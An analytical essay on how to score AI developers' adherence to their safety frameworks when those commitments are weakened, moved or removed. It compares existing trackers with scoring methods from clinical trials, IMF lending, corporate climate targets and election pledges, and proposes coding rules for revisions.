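Both findings can be true because the indicator compares Anthropic's practice with its current text, while the headline compares that text with an earlier one. Anthropic could fully implement version 3.2 without restoring the 2023 commitment to pause, which version 3.2 does not contain. Meta likewise has a "substantially implemented" framework and a weakened pledge.

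The two findings also rest on different evidence. Anthropic's implementation status comes from its own answer to a survey, in which companies chose the highest accurate description from four: no published framework, implementation in progress, substantially implemented or fully implemented. Companies choosing "substantially implemented" were also supposed to say what was missing and when they expected to finish, but the published answers from Anthropic and Meta name nothing. Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", yet the institute's indicator lists its implementation as in progress. Google DeepMind had qualified its answer, saying it had implemented everything required by "the policy and the risks we have detected". The company therefore seems to count commitments that have not yet been triggered as implemented.

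A company can also improve its answer by promising less. Suppose its framework describes twenty safeguards and seventeen are operating. If it deletes the other three from the framework, it can truthfully change its answer from "substantially" to "fully" implemented without doing any more safety work. The survey question does not cover deleted safeguards.

The finding about pauses depends more on the reviewers' judgement. It is well supported for Anthropic, which announced the change itself. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the institute attributes the point to one reviewer in its summary of the domain. Its example for OpenAI is the company's competitor clause, which is a weaker case than Anthropic's because OpenAI's framework still contains a conditional duty to halt development at the Critical level.

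Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This is a good reason to check the old and new wording of each pledge before repeating the finding, though it does not make the finding wrong.

Anthropic's overall grade was also C+ in the winter edition, before it withdrew the commitment to pause. The unchanged grade is not evidence that the reviewers did not mind, or that improvements elsewhere made up for the loss, because the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between the editions, and safety frameworks are one of six domains. If the panel had cut Anthropic's grade for its framework by a full letter, the overall score would have fallen by only a sixth of a point.

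### SaferAI's scores for the text

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, who have a rule for revisions, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject and 100% if its provision is exemplary, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI's first edition, in 2024, also counted model cards and research papers. The researchers dropped these partly because such documents may describe something a company did once, whereas a framework commits the company to continuing.

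When a company updated its framework during the assessment, the researchers rescored the affected criteria and replaced the old scores. A weaker promise therefore lowers the score, as it did for xAI and Google DeepMind. This rule is sensible for grading a text, but the total doesn't show what a company promised earlier. A company that never promised outside testing can get the same score as one that made the promise and then withdrew it, and readers have to consult the researchers' separate discussion of weakened commitments to tell them apart.

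Anthropic's 34% score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which still contained the commitment to pause. Version 3.0 came out after the assessment had closed, so the score doesn't apply to Anthropic's current policy. The Future of Life Institute dates the latest update of SaferAI's ratings to July 2026, so a newer score may already exist. Stelling and colleagues also left out Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework because they found version 2.2 more comprehensive, so their score covers only the voluntary policy.

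The choice of version also affects their benchmark. They calculate that a company adopting the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54%. This "peer ceiling" is useful evidence that stronger promises are feasible. But if the researchers recalculated it from the latest versions alone, it would drop whenever the leading company on some criterion weakened its text and no other company matched the old wording. The ceiling would then understate what a company had already been willing to promise.

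### The White House commitments

A tally can avoid much of this trouble by using a text the companies do not control. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies. They cover subjects such as testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. In July 2024 Apple became the sixteenth company to sign. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and scored all sixteen companies on them.

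A company received a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the excerpt described. OpenAI earned 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%, and Anthropic earned 24. Apple earned four, or 13.3%, but it had signed less than six months before the cutoff. The average was 53%. The scores cover only the work companies disclosed, so a secretive company may have done better than its score suggests. This matters most for the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and disclosure can create risks.

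No signatory could raise its score by rewriting the commitments. For example, the White House text called for a programme to detect insider threats, and Anthropic was the only company to disclose one. When Anthropic narrowed the insider provision of its own framework in May 2025, the White House text stayed the same. But the indicator was yes-or-no, so Anthropic would have kept its point as long as it still had a programme, however many employees its new security standard excluded.

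Even this text had more than one version. In July 2023 the commitments applied to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which brought in companies well behind the leaders. Wang and colleagues scored every company on its flagship model and used both wordings to justify this choice. The companies also said they intended to follow the commitments only until regulation covering the same issues came into force. Anyone repeating the scoring now would have to decide whether laws such as SB 53 have ended some of the commitments.

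Even with the text fixed, the researchers sometimes disagreed about what it meant. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about 76%. They blame much of the disagreement on vague wording, such as the promise to protect children. Meta received the point for that promise because it works with child-protection organisations. The researchers note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the promise.

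Companies averaged 92.2% on the commitment to label AI-generated content, their best result, but many earned its points because they made no audio or image models to which it could apply. In effect, the researchers counted some commitments that did not apply as kept. For example, a company with 11 points out of 30, four of them earned this way, scores 36.7%. If the scorer removed those four indicators, the company would have 7 out of 26, or 26.9%.

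In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website's transparency pages. The Midas Project had spotted the change. President Trump had by then rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the companies' voluntary commitments. Anthropic said it remained committed to them and would add a section showing where its work matched them.

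Anthropic deleted its own copy of the commitments, a text it had no power to change, and then said it still accepted the obligations. The removal looked bad, but it did not amend the commitments, so a scorer should record that the company had stopped displaying them and continue to score it on all 30 indicators. The removal did not affect the published scores, because the evidence for them ended in December 2024.

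In a later round, deleting pages could lower a company's score, because the researchers give points only for conduct that a company documents. This gives companies the opposite incentive from scoring a framework's current text. The researchers mention that companies often take down old documents, which made evidence harder to collect.

### Trackers and logs

The Midas Project (2025) used another outside text. When the deadline set in Seoul arrived in February 2025, it published a tracker of the sixteen original signatories and reported that most, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not delivered everything they had promised. Meta had already published a framework, so publication alone was not enough to pass.

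The tracker combines two standards. The promise to produce a framework comes from the Seoul text, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced and which no company can edit alone. The grade for each framework depends mainly on the company's current wording, and the plan at launch was to update grades as companies released or changed their policies. A developer that later weakened its framework could therefore lose marks for quality but keep the credit for publishing one. A tracker could also check each revision for the public reasons that the Seoul text requires.

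Watchtower, the Midas Project's log of policy changes and violations, comes closest to using both the old and the new text. Gallagher sorts recent cases by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed the rules. xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 is a case of ignoring the rules, and Anthropic's version 3.0 is a case of changing them.

One of Gallagher's examples of evasion concerns Google. On 12 February 2026 the company released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. It later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the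 update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

If she is right, Google misdescribed the model, but the further tests may still have satisfied the framework. The label "evading" implies a motive, which outsiders cannot establish. Distinguishing a violation from a change is easier to defend, since anyone can check which wording applied on 12 February. It also lets the Midas Project record a withdrawn promise without calling it a breach.

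A log like this does not produce an adherence rate, because it has no denominator. Ten entries for one company and two for another could mean that the first behaves worse, publishes more promises or attracts more scrutiny. Gallagher gives no rule for how large a change in wording must be to be logged.

AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's project, has a page listing companies' commitments and a scorecard for their safety practices. When he announced the page, he said it was "not connected to the scorecard". He intended to keep the list up to date, but he did not say in the announcement whether a withdrawn promise stays on it. The Future of Life Institute dates the site's last update to September 2025, five months before Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause.

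Scores for practice can differ widely from scores for promises. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas they scored the two companies' frameworks at 20% and 21%. They attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since Meta's framework was more specific about how harm might occur and about monitoring after release.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's commitment to pause on 24 February 2026 makes a convenient test of all these approaches:

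| Tally | Text used | Rule for a changed text | Where the withdrawal appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Recent framework, version 3.2 for Anthropic | None published | A headline finding, with an unknown effect on the grade |
| Stelling and colleagues | Framework at the time of assessment, version 2.2 for Anthropic | Score again and replace the old result | Not in the 34% |
| Wang and colleagues | White House commitments | Companies cannot amend the text | Nowhere, since none of the 30 indicators concerns pausing |
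| The Midas Project's Seoul tracker | Seoul commitments, plus each company's framework | Update the grade | In the framework's grade, if updated |
| The Midas Project's Watchtower | Old and new wording | Log changes as well as violations | As a change to the rules |
| AI Lab Watch's commitments page | List of promises | None announced | Not through the scorecard, which is separate |

### Compliance audits in 2026

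These tallies rely mainly on public documents and companies' own answers. An auditor with access to internal records could settle many questions that these sources leave open, but such audits are only beginning. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that outside checks on compliance with safety frameworks were still limited. She adds that a new organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, has started building the means to carry out such checks.

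Illinois has gone further than California or New York here. The Future of Life Institute lists the state's SB 315 among laws in force or due to take effect. According to the institute's summary, large developers must write a framework, comply with it and hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. Like the California statute, the law refers to the version of the framework in force. An auditor could therefore certify that a developer had followed its framework all year even if the developer had deleted the framework's strictest provision in January.

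Anthropic's own yearly review is to cover whether the company followed "this policy's main procedural commitments". For 2026, the reviewer will have to decide which of the year's several versions to apply. Suppose Anthropic gave an unredacted risk report to 250 employees in June, when the policy promised it to everyone with regular clearance. If more than 250 employees had that clearance, Anthropic would have broken its promise. Giving the report to the same number in August would have satisfied version 3.4, the July wording, which requires only 200. A reviewer who applied version 3.4 to the whole year would miss the June breach.

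## How other fields score promises that were changed or dropped

Promises in other fields, like those of AI companies, sometimes change before anyone can check them. Medical researchers change what a trial will measure, governments renegotiate the terms of their loans, companies drop climate targets, and political parties bargain away parts of their manifestos. In each field, anyone reporting the percentage of promises kept has had to decide how to count those that were changed or dropped.

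### Outcomes set before a clinical trial

Before a clinical trial begins, the researchers are supposed to list in a public registry the outcomes they will measure to judge the treatment. Suppose they register blood pressure as the main outcome, find that the drug didn't improve it, and then publish a paper about headaches, which did improve. If a trial measures enough things, at least one is likely to improve by chance, so readers need to know that the main outcome was originally blood pressure.

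In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) looked for such switches in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those set before the trial started. Their baseline was the trial's protocol, or detailed plan, and they used the registry entry only if they could find no protocol that established the earlier outcomes. If the researchers had amended the entry, the team searched the registry's archive for the last version from before the trial started, which was not always the first.

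Researchers correctly reported 76% of the 97 main outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying these were new. In 58 of the 67 trials, there was a discrepancy that called for a correction.

If the researchers openly declared a change, however, Goldacre and colleagues counted the outcome as correctly reported. They followed CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows changes after a trial has started if the paper discloses and explains them. They did not judge whether the explanations were good.

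The resulting score measures honesty about changes, so a trial that openly replaced its main outcome could get full marks. That is reasonable in medicine, because a reader who knows about the switch can discount the result. It would work less well for AI safety, because announcing that a test has been dropped does not protect the people an untested model might harm. Under the COMPare rule, Anthropic's open withdrawal of its commitment to pause would count as correct, while OpenAI's removal of its workstream on new risks, which its changelog did not mention, would count as a discrepancy. Both results are useful, but they do not show whether either company kept its original promise.

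Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the journals, objected that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" and that COMPare treated every change as bad science. This was unfair, because COMPare didn't count declared changes against a trial. Their better objection was that registry entries can be vague or out of date. Only 29 of the trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, and for one trial COMPare found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, two in registries and one in a protocol. Anyone scoring a developer with two overlapping frameworks will have similar trouble finding a single baseline.

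Each trial took between one and seven hours to assess, and a second researcher and then a senior colleague checked the result. The team posted its coding sheets online so that anyone could dispute them, and learned of two errors among 756 discrepancies.

### Patients who stop treatment

Patients in a drug trial also change course, by stopping the drug or switching to a different one. Researchers assign patients to groups at random so that the groups are alike at the start. If they later exclude everyone who stopped, they may be left mostly with people the drug suited. Under the intention-to-treat principle, they keep every patient in their original group, and follow and assess them whether or not the treatment went to plan.

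The International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, covers this subject in its E9(R1) guideline. ICH (2020) asks researchers to describe the question they want to answer, including how they will treat "intercurrent events", such as a patient stopping the assigned treatment, taking an additional one or dying. ECRIN, a European clinical research network, lists five strategies from the guideline:

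- Under a treatment policy strategy, researchers ignore the event and use the patient's final result.
- Under a composite strategy, they make the event part of the outcome, usually by counting it as a failure.
- Under a while-on-treatment strategy, they stop the count at the event and use the results up to that point.
- Under a hypothetical strategy, they estimate what would have happened without the event.
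- Under a principal stratum strategy, they study only the kind of patient who would not have had the event.

The first three are the most useful for scoring promises because they don't require guessing what would have happened otherwise. They can give different results from the same data. Suppose researchers assign 100 patients to take a blood-pressure drug for six months. Eighty take it throughout, and 60 of those have healthy blood pressure at the end. The other 20 stop early. Ten of them have healthy blood pressure on the day they stop, but only four have it at six months.

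| Treatment of the 20 who stopped | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the stop and use the final result | (60 + 4) ÷ 100 | 64% |
| Count the stop as failure | 60 ÷ 100 | 60% |
| Use the result on the day they stopped | (60 + 10) ÷ 100 | 70% |
| Leave these patients out | 60 ÷ 80 | 75% |

Leaving the patients out gives the highest rate and violates the intention-to-treat principle. Removing a deleted provision from both the numerator and the denominator of a tally is much the same.

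If we treat a deletion as the event that interrupts a promise, the other rows also have counterparts. A scorer who ignores the deletion keeps checking the developer's conduct against the original text. Counting the deletion as a failure is harsher, because the developer loses the mark even if it still does what the old provision required. Under that rule, Anthropic would get no credit towards its old commitment for delaying a model in November 2026. A scorer who stops counting at the deletion credits the developer's earlier conduct and ignores its later conduct, which is close to scoring against the version in force.

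The guideline does not name a best strategy, and a draft posted by the FDA, the US drug regulator, questioned whether a treatment policy strategy "always targets the treatment effect of greatest relevance". If many patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug, the two groups' final results may look alike even though the drug works. Researchers could also pick the strategy that gives the most flattering result, so the guideline requires them to state their choice in the trial's protocol. People scoring AI commitments could likewise publish their rule for deletions before they look at any company's record.

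People who apply the guideline still disagree about which events they must list in advance. In questions sent to ICH in December 2025, EIWG (2025), a working group on putting the guideline into practice, reported no consensus on whether to choose events by how often they occur or by how much they matter clinically. It also noted that some people see an advantage in the treatment policy strategy because it can cover events nobody foresaw. Scoring against the original text has the same advantage, because the scorer does not need to predict every way in which a developer might move, split or reword a provision.

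### Conditions on IMF loans

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in economic trouble on condition that they carry out reforms, such as restructuring banks or improving tax collection. It pays in instalments, after reviews of the government's progress. Its *Monitoring of Fund Arrangements (MONA)* database stores the conditions at loan approval and after each completed review, so researchers can still find earlier terms after the parties have changed them.

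In *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs*, written for the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, Kincaid and Lamdany (2018) used these records to calculate how often governments complied with structural conditions, which concern reforms to institutions and laws. The database's summary reports sort conditions into six classes: met, met with delay, partially met, delayed, cancelled and not met. Kincaid and Lamdany counted only "met" as compliance. By that rule, governments complied with 52% of structural conditions in 2003–07 and 57% in 2010–17.

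The choice of rule can change the score considerably. Suppose a government has ten conditions and meets five on time, two late and one partially, while one is cancelled and one is missed. The strict rule gives 50%. Accepting late compliance would raise this to 70%, and keeping the strict rule but leaving out the cancelled condition would give 5/9, or about 56%. All three could be called compliance rates, and a reader could not tell from the number which rule the researcher had used.

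The six classes do not include "waived". A waiver is a separate decision by the Fund's Executive Board to excuse a government that has missed a binding condition, so that the loan can continue. The government has still missed the condition, so a scorer who counted it as met would be measuring the lender's leniency as well as the borrower's conduct.

*Unimplementable by design* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) looks at whole loans. Of 668 IMF programmes approved between 1980 and 2009, compliance problems interrupted 371, and 241 of those (36% of all programmes) never resumed. But a government could miss several conditions, receive waivers and still avoid an interruption. Interruption rates would also be hard to compare with later years, because in 2009 the Fund abolished structural performance criteria, a type of binding condition. A missed reform no longer stops a loan automatically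 unless the Fund required it in advance, so interruptions could become rarer without governments keeping more of their promises.

Kincaid and Lamdany's compliance rate excludes conditions from programmes that governments did not complete, because the summary reports leave them out. These programmes are likely to have the worst records, so Kincaid and Lamdany expect the omission to raise the rate, though they doubt that it affects the trend. The missing programmes are a closer parallel to deleted AI provisions than the cancelled conditions are, because they disappear from the calculation altogether.

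A missed condition can also return under another label. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that the Fund took two conditions Pakistan had repeatedly missed and made them "prior actions", steps that a government must complete before the Board will approve the next stage. Pakistan then completed both. A scorer who treated every entry as a new promise would record two failures and two successes, although Pakistan had made only two promises and kept both late. To avoid this double counting, a scorer of AI commitments has to link each provision to those that replace it.

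Even an accurate compliance rate may be a poor measure of reform. Kincaid and Lamdany recount that the same office, in its 2007 evaluation, examined 1,306 conditions from 43 programmes and judged that fewer than 5% would by themselves bring lasting change. Compliance was only weakly related to later reform in the same area. Reinsberg and colleagues report that programmes with more conditions were more likely to fail. They blame departments within the Fund for adding their own favourite reforms, and governments for accepting the list because they expected unmet conditions to be forgiven later. One loan to Indonesia had 117 conditions, and the Fund's official historian said "everybody recognized it was impossible" to meet them all.

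AI developers can't use that excuse as easily. A government in a crisis may have to accept a list that somebody else wrote, but a developer writes its own framework and could have promised less.

### Climate targets that disappeared

In 2017 the Finnish airline Finnair said that by 2020 it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% from 2013 levels. When 2020 came, the target did not appear in its financial statements. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the company had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

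The new targets did not show whether Finnair had met the old one, though they may well have been more ambitious. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, found many similar cases among 1,041 firms with targets for 2020. They used answers to annual questionnaires from CDP, the largest source of companies' climate disclosures, and sorted the targets by the last year the firm reported on them. The 2021 questionnaire covered 2020, the target year.

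| Label | Rule for a target | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | The firm's last report on it gave 100% progress or the status "achieved" | 633 (60.8%) |
| Failed | The firm still reported on it in 2021 and had not achieved it | 88 (8.5%) |
| Disappeared | The firm stopped reporting on it before 2021 and had not achieved it | 320 (30.7%) |

Of the 721 firms with a known result, 633 (88%) met their targets. The rate falls to 61% when the denominator also includes the firms that stopped reporting on their targets.

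Neither figure is quite right. Jiang and colleagues think the disappeared group includes both firms that quietly dropped a target they expected to miss and firms that replaced one with something more ambitious. They used emissions data to check the disappeared firms whose targets were for total emissions, and found that 63.2% would have missed. If that share held for all 320, which nobody has established, the overall success rate would be about 72%. The check still supports a separate category for disappeared targets, because counting them all as failures would have been wrong for over a third of the firms checked, and leaving them all out would have hidden the misses among the rest.

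The label also misses some disappearances. Jiang and colleagues gave each firm one verdict and called it "disappeared" only if it had no achieved or failed target, so a firm that met one target, failed none and silently dropped another counted as "achieved". They also left out firms that had stopped answering CDP and relied on firms' own progress reports, although they checked that the firms they labelled as failures had cut emissions by less. An AI tally would avoid the problem of single verdicts if it scored each provision separately.

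Jiang and colleagues found news coverage of only three of the 88 failed targets and none of the 320 that disappeared. All three firms in the news had admitted the failure in their own reports, so the researchers worried that candid firms may suffer more than those that hide a failure. By contrast, firms had gained better environmental ratings and more favourable coverage when they announced the targets.

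Firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure had lower success rates because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that pressure to meet a target may lead firms to drop it rather than miss it, or that firms elsewhere may report their success less reliably. If the first explanation is right, laws such as California's SB 53 could have a similar side effect, because a developer that faces a penalty for breaking its current framework has a reason to remove difficult provisions beforehand.

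### Pledges in election manifestos

Political scientists have an easier baseline because a party cannot rewrite its manifesto after the election. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) compared manifestos with what later governments did in 12 countries. It counted a statement as a pledge only if an outsider could test whether the promised action or result had happened. "We support" could introduce a pledge if the party clearly backed something specific, but a promise that the government would show respect for families was too vague, even if it began with "we will". By this definition, a tally of AI commitments could include a mildly worded but testable provision and leave out a solemn but vague one.

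The researchers then classified each pledge as fully, partially or not fulfilled. If a party promises to cut a tax rate from 20% to 15% and the government cuts it to 17.5%, the party has partially fulfilled its pledge. A developer that promised three outside tests of a model and carried out two would also fit this category.

In the accepted manuscript of Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), parties that entered government at least partially fulfilled 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges, or 59%. The figure was 86% in the United Kingdom, where every government studied was a single-party majority. The manuscript covers 18,743 pledges, including those of opposition parties, from 54 campaigns. The journal version covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns, so its percentages may differ slightly.

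The measure's main weakness is that it counts promises fulfilled "at least partially". The data for Italy and Spain did not separate partial from full success, so the researchers merged the two categories to compare all 12 countries. A government that half-fulfilled every promise would therefore score 100%. Anyone scoring AI commitments with a middle category should report that category separately, or at least state how much credit it earns.

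Thomson and colleagues also tested whether different people would code the same text the same way. When nine of them searched part of a Canadian manifesto for pledges, pairs of coders agreed 74% of the time on average. When seven of them judged whether parties had fulfilled 40 pledges, they agreed 93% of the time. People seem to disagree more about what counts as a promise than about whether someone kept it. But all seven judges worked from evidence that a country specialist had already collected. Judging an AI company would be harder, because the company holds much of the evidence.

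Scoring a coalition party against its original manifesto can be unfair, because the party may have to give up some pledges to form a government. Thomson and colleagues still used the original pledges rather than the coalition's agreement, but they compared results across types of government and found that parties governing alone fulfilled significantly more. Scorers can likewise hold an AI developer to its original commitment and report its reasons for a revision alongside the result.

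The method also gives parties credit for outcomes they did not cause. In Germany, 45% of opposition parties' pledges were at least partly fulfilled, sometimes because a governing party had promised the same thing. Similarly, an AI developer that promised an outside test would get credit for commissioning one even if it did so only because the law required it. The tally would be acceptable as a measure of what companies do, but poor as a measure of how much their promises influence them.

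### Applying these rules to AI frameworks

Several of these rules can be applied to AI commitments with little change. If someone has saved the old text, a scorer can give provisions that have disappeared a separate label, keep them in the denominator and use a middle category for partial compliance. The detailed rules for AI provisions need more care, but a scorer can still keep a list of what each company used to promise.

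The COMPare team's cutoff is harder to transfer to AI. Researchers are allowed to change a trial's outcomes before it begins because they have no results yet that could influence the change. A developer usually knows a lot about a model before releasing it, so revising its framework a week before release is more like changing a trial's outcomes after seeing the data. The closest equivalent would be to score the developer against the framework in force when it began training the model. But outsiders often do not know when training began, and a standing duty such as protecting model weights applies to many models at once.

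Promises in the other fields also have due dates. A trial ends, the IMF sets a date for testing each condition, the climate targets expired in 2020, and a government's term runs out. Many AI provisions are conditional, so they could fall due at any time or never. None of the four methods covers a promise that a company deletes before it is triggered, when nobody can know whether the company would have kept it.

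A larger difference is that in other fields, someone besides the promiser usually keeps the old text or has a say in changing it. Trial registries keep dated versions that researchers cannot erase, and a government that misses a binding IMF condition has to ask the Fund for a waiver. An AI developer can revise its framework without anyone else's approval, even where the law requires it to publish its reasons.

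An outside party helps only if it is willing to act. Goldacre and colleagues sent five journals 58 correction letters, one for each misreported trial. The journals published 23, and two of them rejected every letter. At the IMF, some Board directors told Kincaid and Lamdany that staff would call a reform critical when a loan began, then recommend continuing the loan after the government had delayed the reform. A lender that wants its programme to succeed has a reason to be lenient, and a regulator that wants AI companies to stay in a voluntary scheme might have one too.

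The nearest thing to a registry for AI frameworks is probably the EU's AI Office, which should receive each new version from companies that have signed the Code of Practice. It could hold the original texts even if a company took them off its website. But the public may see only a summary, so an independent scorer may still have to rely on whoever saved a copy.

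## Coding rules for amended and removed commitments

A saved copy of the old text is only useful if people can agree on how to compare it with the new one. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, has written the most detailed rules for this so far and used them to trace 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Zhu's rules cover only the wording. The procedure below adapts them and adds a judgement of what the developer did:

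1. Save every version and choose the baseline.
2. Split each version into provisions.
3. Match the provisions across versions.
4. Label each one as unchanged, strengthened, weakened, replaced, moved or removed.
5. Record the date of the change, the notice the developer gave, its stated reason and how close the change came to a release.
6. Judge the developer's conduct against the old text and, separately, against the new one.

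Two coders should work through steps 2 to 6 without seeing each other's answers.

### Saving and splitting the texts

Saving one file per version number is not enough, because developers sometimes replace a document without renumbering it. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most fixed links or typos, but one by Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework by dropping models that only match the best existing ones. To catch these edits, Zhu stores a hash of each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing even one character changes the hash.

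Coders also need the developer's changelogs, announcements and related policies. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework had gone through four versions by July 2026, but the company had taken the first three off its website by the time Zhu collected it. Readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but can't check this against the old wording.

In Zhu's codebook, a sentence is a commitment if the developer is its subject and it says the developer must, will, aims to or may do something. A plain present-tense statement such as "we test every model" counts as a firm promise. Definitions and descriptions of risk do not count. This rule is too broad for scoring conduct, because a company cannot violate a sentence that says only what it may do. Coders should still keep the weak sentences for matching, since amendments often turn a firm promise into a weak one.

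Coders also have to decide how finely to split the text. A promise to test for biological, chemical and cyber risks could be one provision or three. Zhu found that developers' own accounts failed to clearly identify 64% of important changes when the unit was a single commitment, but 49% when it was a whole section. A workable rule is to split a sentence only where the developer could keep one part and break another, and to use the same split for every later version.

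### Matching and labelling

For each provision in the earlier version, a coder looks for the passage in the later version that covers the same subject and the same kind of duty, even if it has been renumbered or moved to another chapter. The coder then searches the later version for provisions that have no predecessor.

Under Zhu's rules, a change in wording matters if it alters the scope of the duty, its trigger, who has to act, how firm the obligation is, how much the developer discloses, or what must follow from a result. Firmness has four levels, from strongest to weakest: "must" and "will"; "aim to" and "intend to"; "may" and "consider"; and "recommend".

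| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None of the six things differs | A threshold with a new number and the same meaning |
| Strengthened | The new text forbids more and permits nothing extra | A promise of one outside test becomes a promise of three |
| Weakened | The new text permits more and forbids nothing extra | Microsoft will discuss improving its framework at least every twelve months, where it had promised every six |
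| Replaced | Each text forbids something the other permits | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests and promises to review its thresholds |
| Moved | The counterpart is in another document | Anthropic's security audits, now in its compliance framework |
| Removed | No counterpart of any strength exists | Anthropic's promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards |

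Coding changes between versions can take a lot of work. Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy to version 3.0 and found that 60 had changed in a way that mattered, including 56 that were weakened, moved or removed. Version 3.0 also contained 26 new commitments.

Zhu has no label for replacement and codes any change that loosens a commitment in one respect and tightens it in another as weakened, with a flag. Leaving out the flagged changes lowers the share of changes that loosened a commitment only from 75% to 70%, so the rule barely affects the overall result. It matters more for individual provisions. Meta's 2026 revision changed its response to a high-risk model, in the words of its changelog, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but it also requires strong additional evidence that the safeguards resist attack. Coding this change only as "weakened"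 omits the new evidence requirement. A coder who uses "replaced" should list both the loosening and the new requirement.

Coders should compare complete sentences, because excerpts can mislead. Google DeepMind's threshold for accelerating AI research used to cover a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate research, but version 3.0 covers only one that "has been used" for this. This weakens the threshold, because a model that could double the pace of research but had not yet been used for it would cross only the old one. Version 3.0 also drops the example of a twofold speed-up, and a coder who saw only that change might find the new wording vaguer but not clearly weaker.

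A moved provision needs a second label for its strength, because "moved" records only where it went. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected its security audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments and tests by industry-renowned experts. In the compliance framework, the company states that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Zhu codes the provision as relocated, which is accurate but omits that it became weaker.

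Weakened and removed commitments are also easy to confuse. Zhu first coded OpenAI's 2023 promise to keep enabling external research and government access as removed, but changed this to weakened on re-examination because the 2025 text has a clause under which OpenAI may use outside evaluators. Coders should search the whole later document before coding a commitment as removed.

### Recording how the developer made the change

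For each changed provision, coders record the date the new wording took effect and the date the public could first read it. They score compliance against the new text from the later of the two dates. They also record the number of days until the next release that the old provision would have governed. For Anthropic's change to its insider rule in May 2025, that was eight days.

Zhu sorts notice into four classes. A change is announced if the developer's account of the revision identifies the commitment and the direction in which it changed. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without stating what happened to it. It is silent if the account does not identify the change. The fourth class covers revisions for which the developer gave no account. Microsoft's changelog, for example, mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory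 obligations". This is partial notice because a reader would not learn that the interval had doubled.

Developers that gave some account of their changes did not mention 30% of them and announced another 34% only in part. If partial notice counts as silence, they were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. If only complete silence counts, the figures are 33% and 30%. Developers therefore seem to describe weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings, but to omit them about as often.

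Coders should record the developer's stated reason for the change verbatim in a separate column and note whether it concerns new evidence about the danger, the cost of compliance, competitors or the law. The reason should not affect the label.

Anthropic's archive of roadmap goals already contains most of what coders need. It gives each goal's original wording, target date and outcome, and the dates on which the company set and removed it. It covers both completed goals and those that Anthropic has "meaningfully" modified. A similar page for each provision of the main policy would save coders most of the work, although Anthropic would still decide which modifications were meaningful.

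### The grid of outcomes

Coders then judge conduct twice. The first three rows of the table list different things Microsoft might hypothetically do after lengthening the interval between its discussions.

| Outcome | Old text | New text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met both | Met | Met | Microsoft holds its next discussion after five months |
| Met only the new text | Not met | Met, or no duty remains | Microsoft holds it after nine months |
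| Met neither | Not met | Not met | Microsoft holds it after fourteen months |
| Met the old text after its withdrawal | Met | No duty remains | Anthropic holds back a model in November 2026 to improve its protections |
| Untriggered | Condition not met | Condition not met | OpenAI's duty to halt development at the Critical level in biology |
| Unknown | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | Anthropic's controls on insiders in early May 2025 |

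The developer in the opening example belongs in the second row. It deleted its promise of outside testing and then released an untested model. The new text no longer required testing, so the release could not violate it.

The fourth row credits a developer for keeping a promise it no longer has to keep. It applies only to conduct that coders can see. Eadicicco reports a pause in releases, but Anthropic's old promise was about training, so its entry stays unknown.

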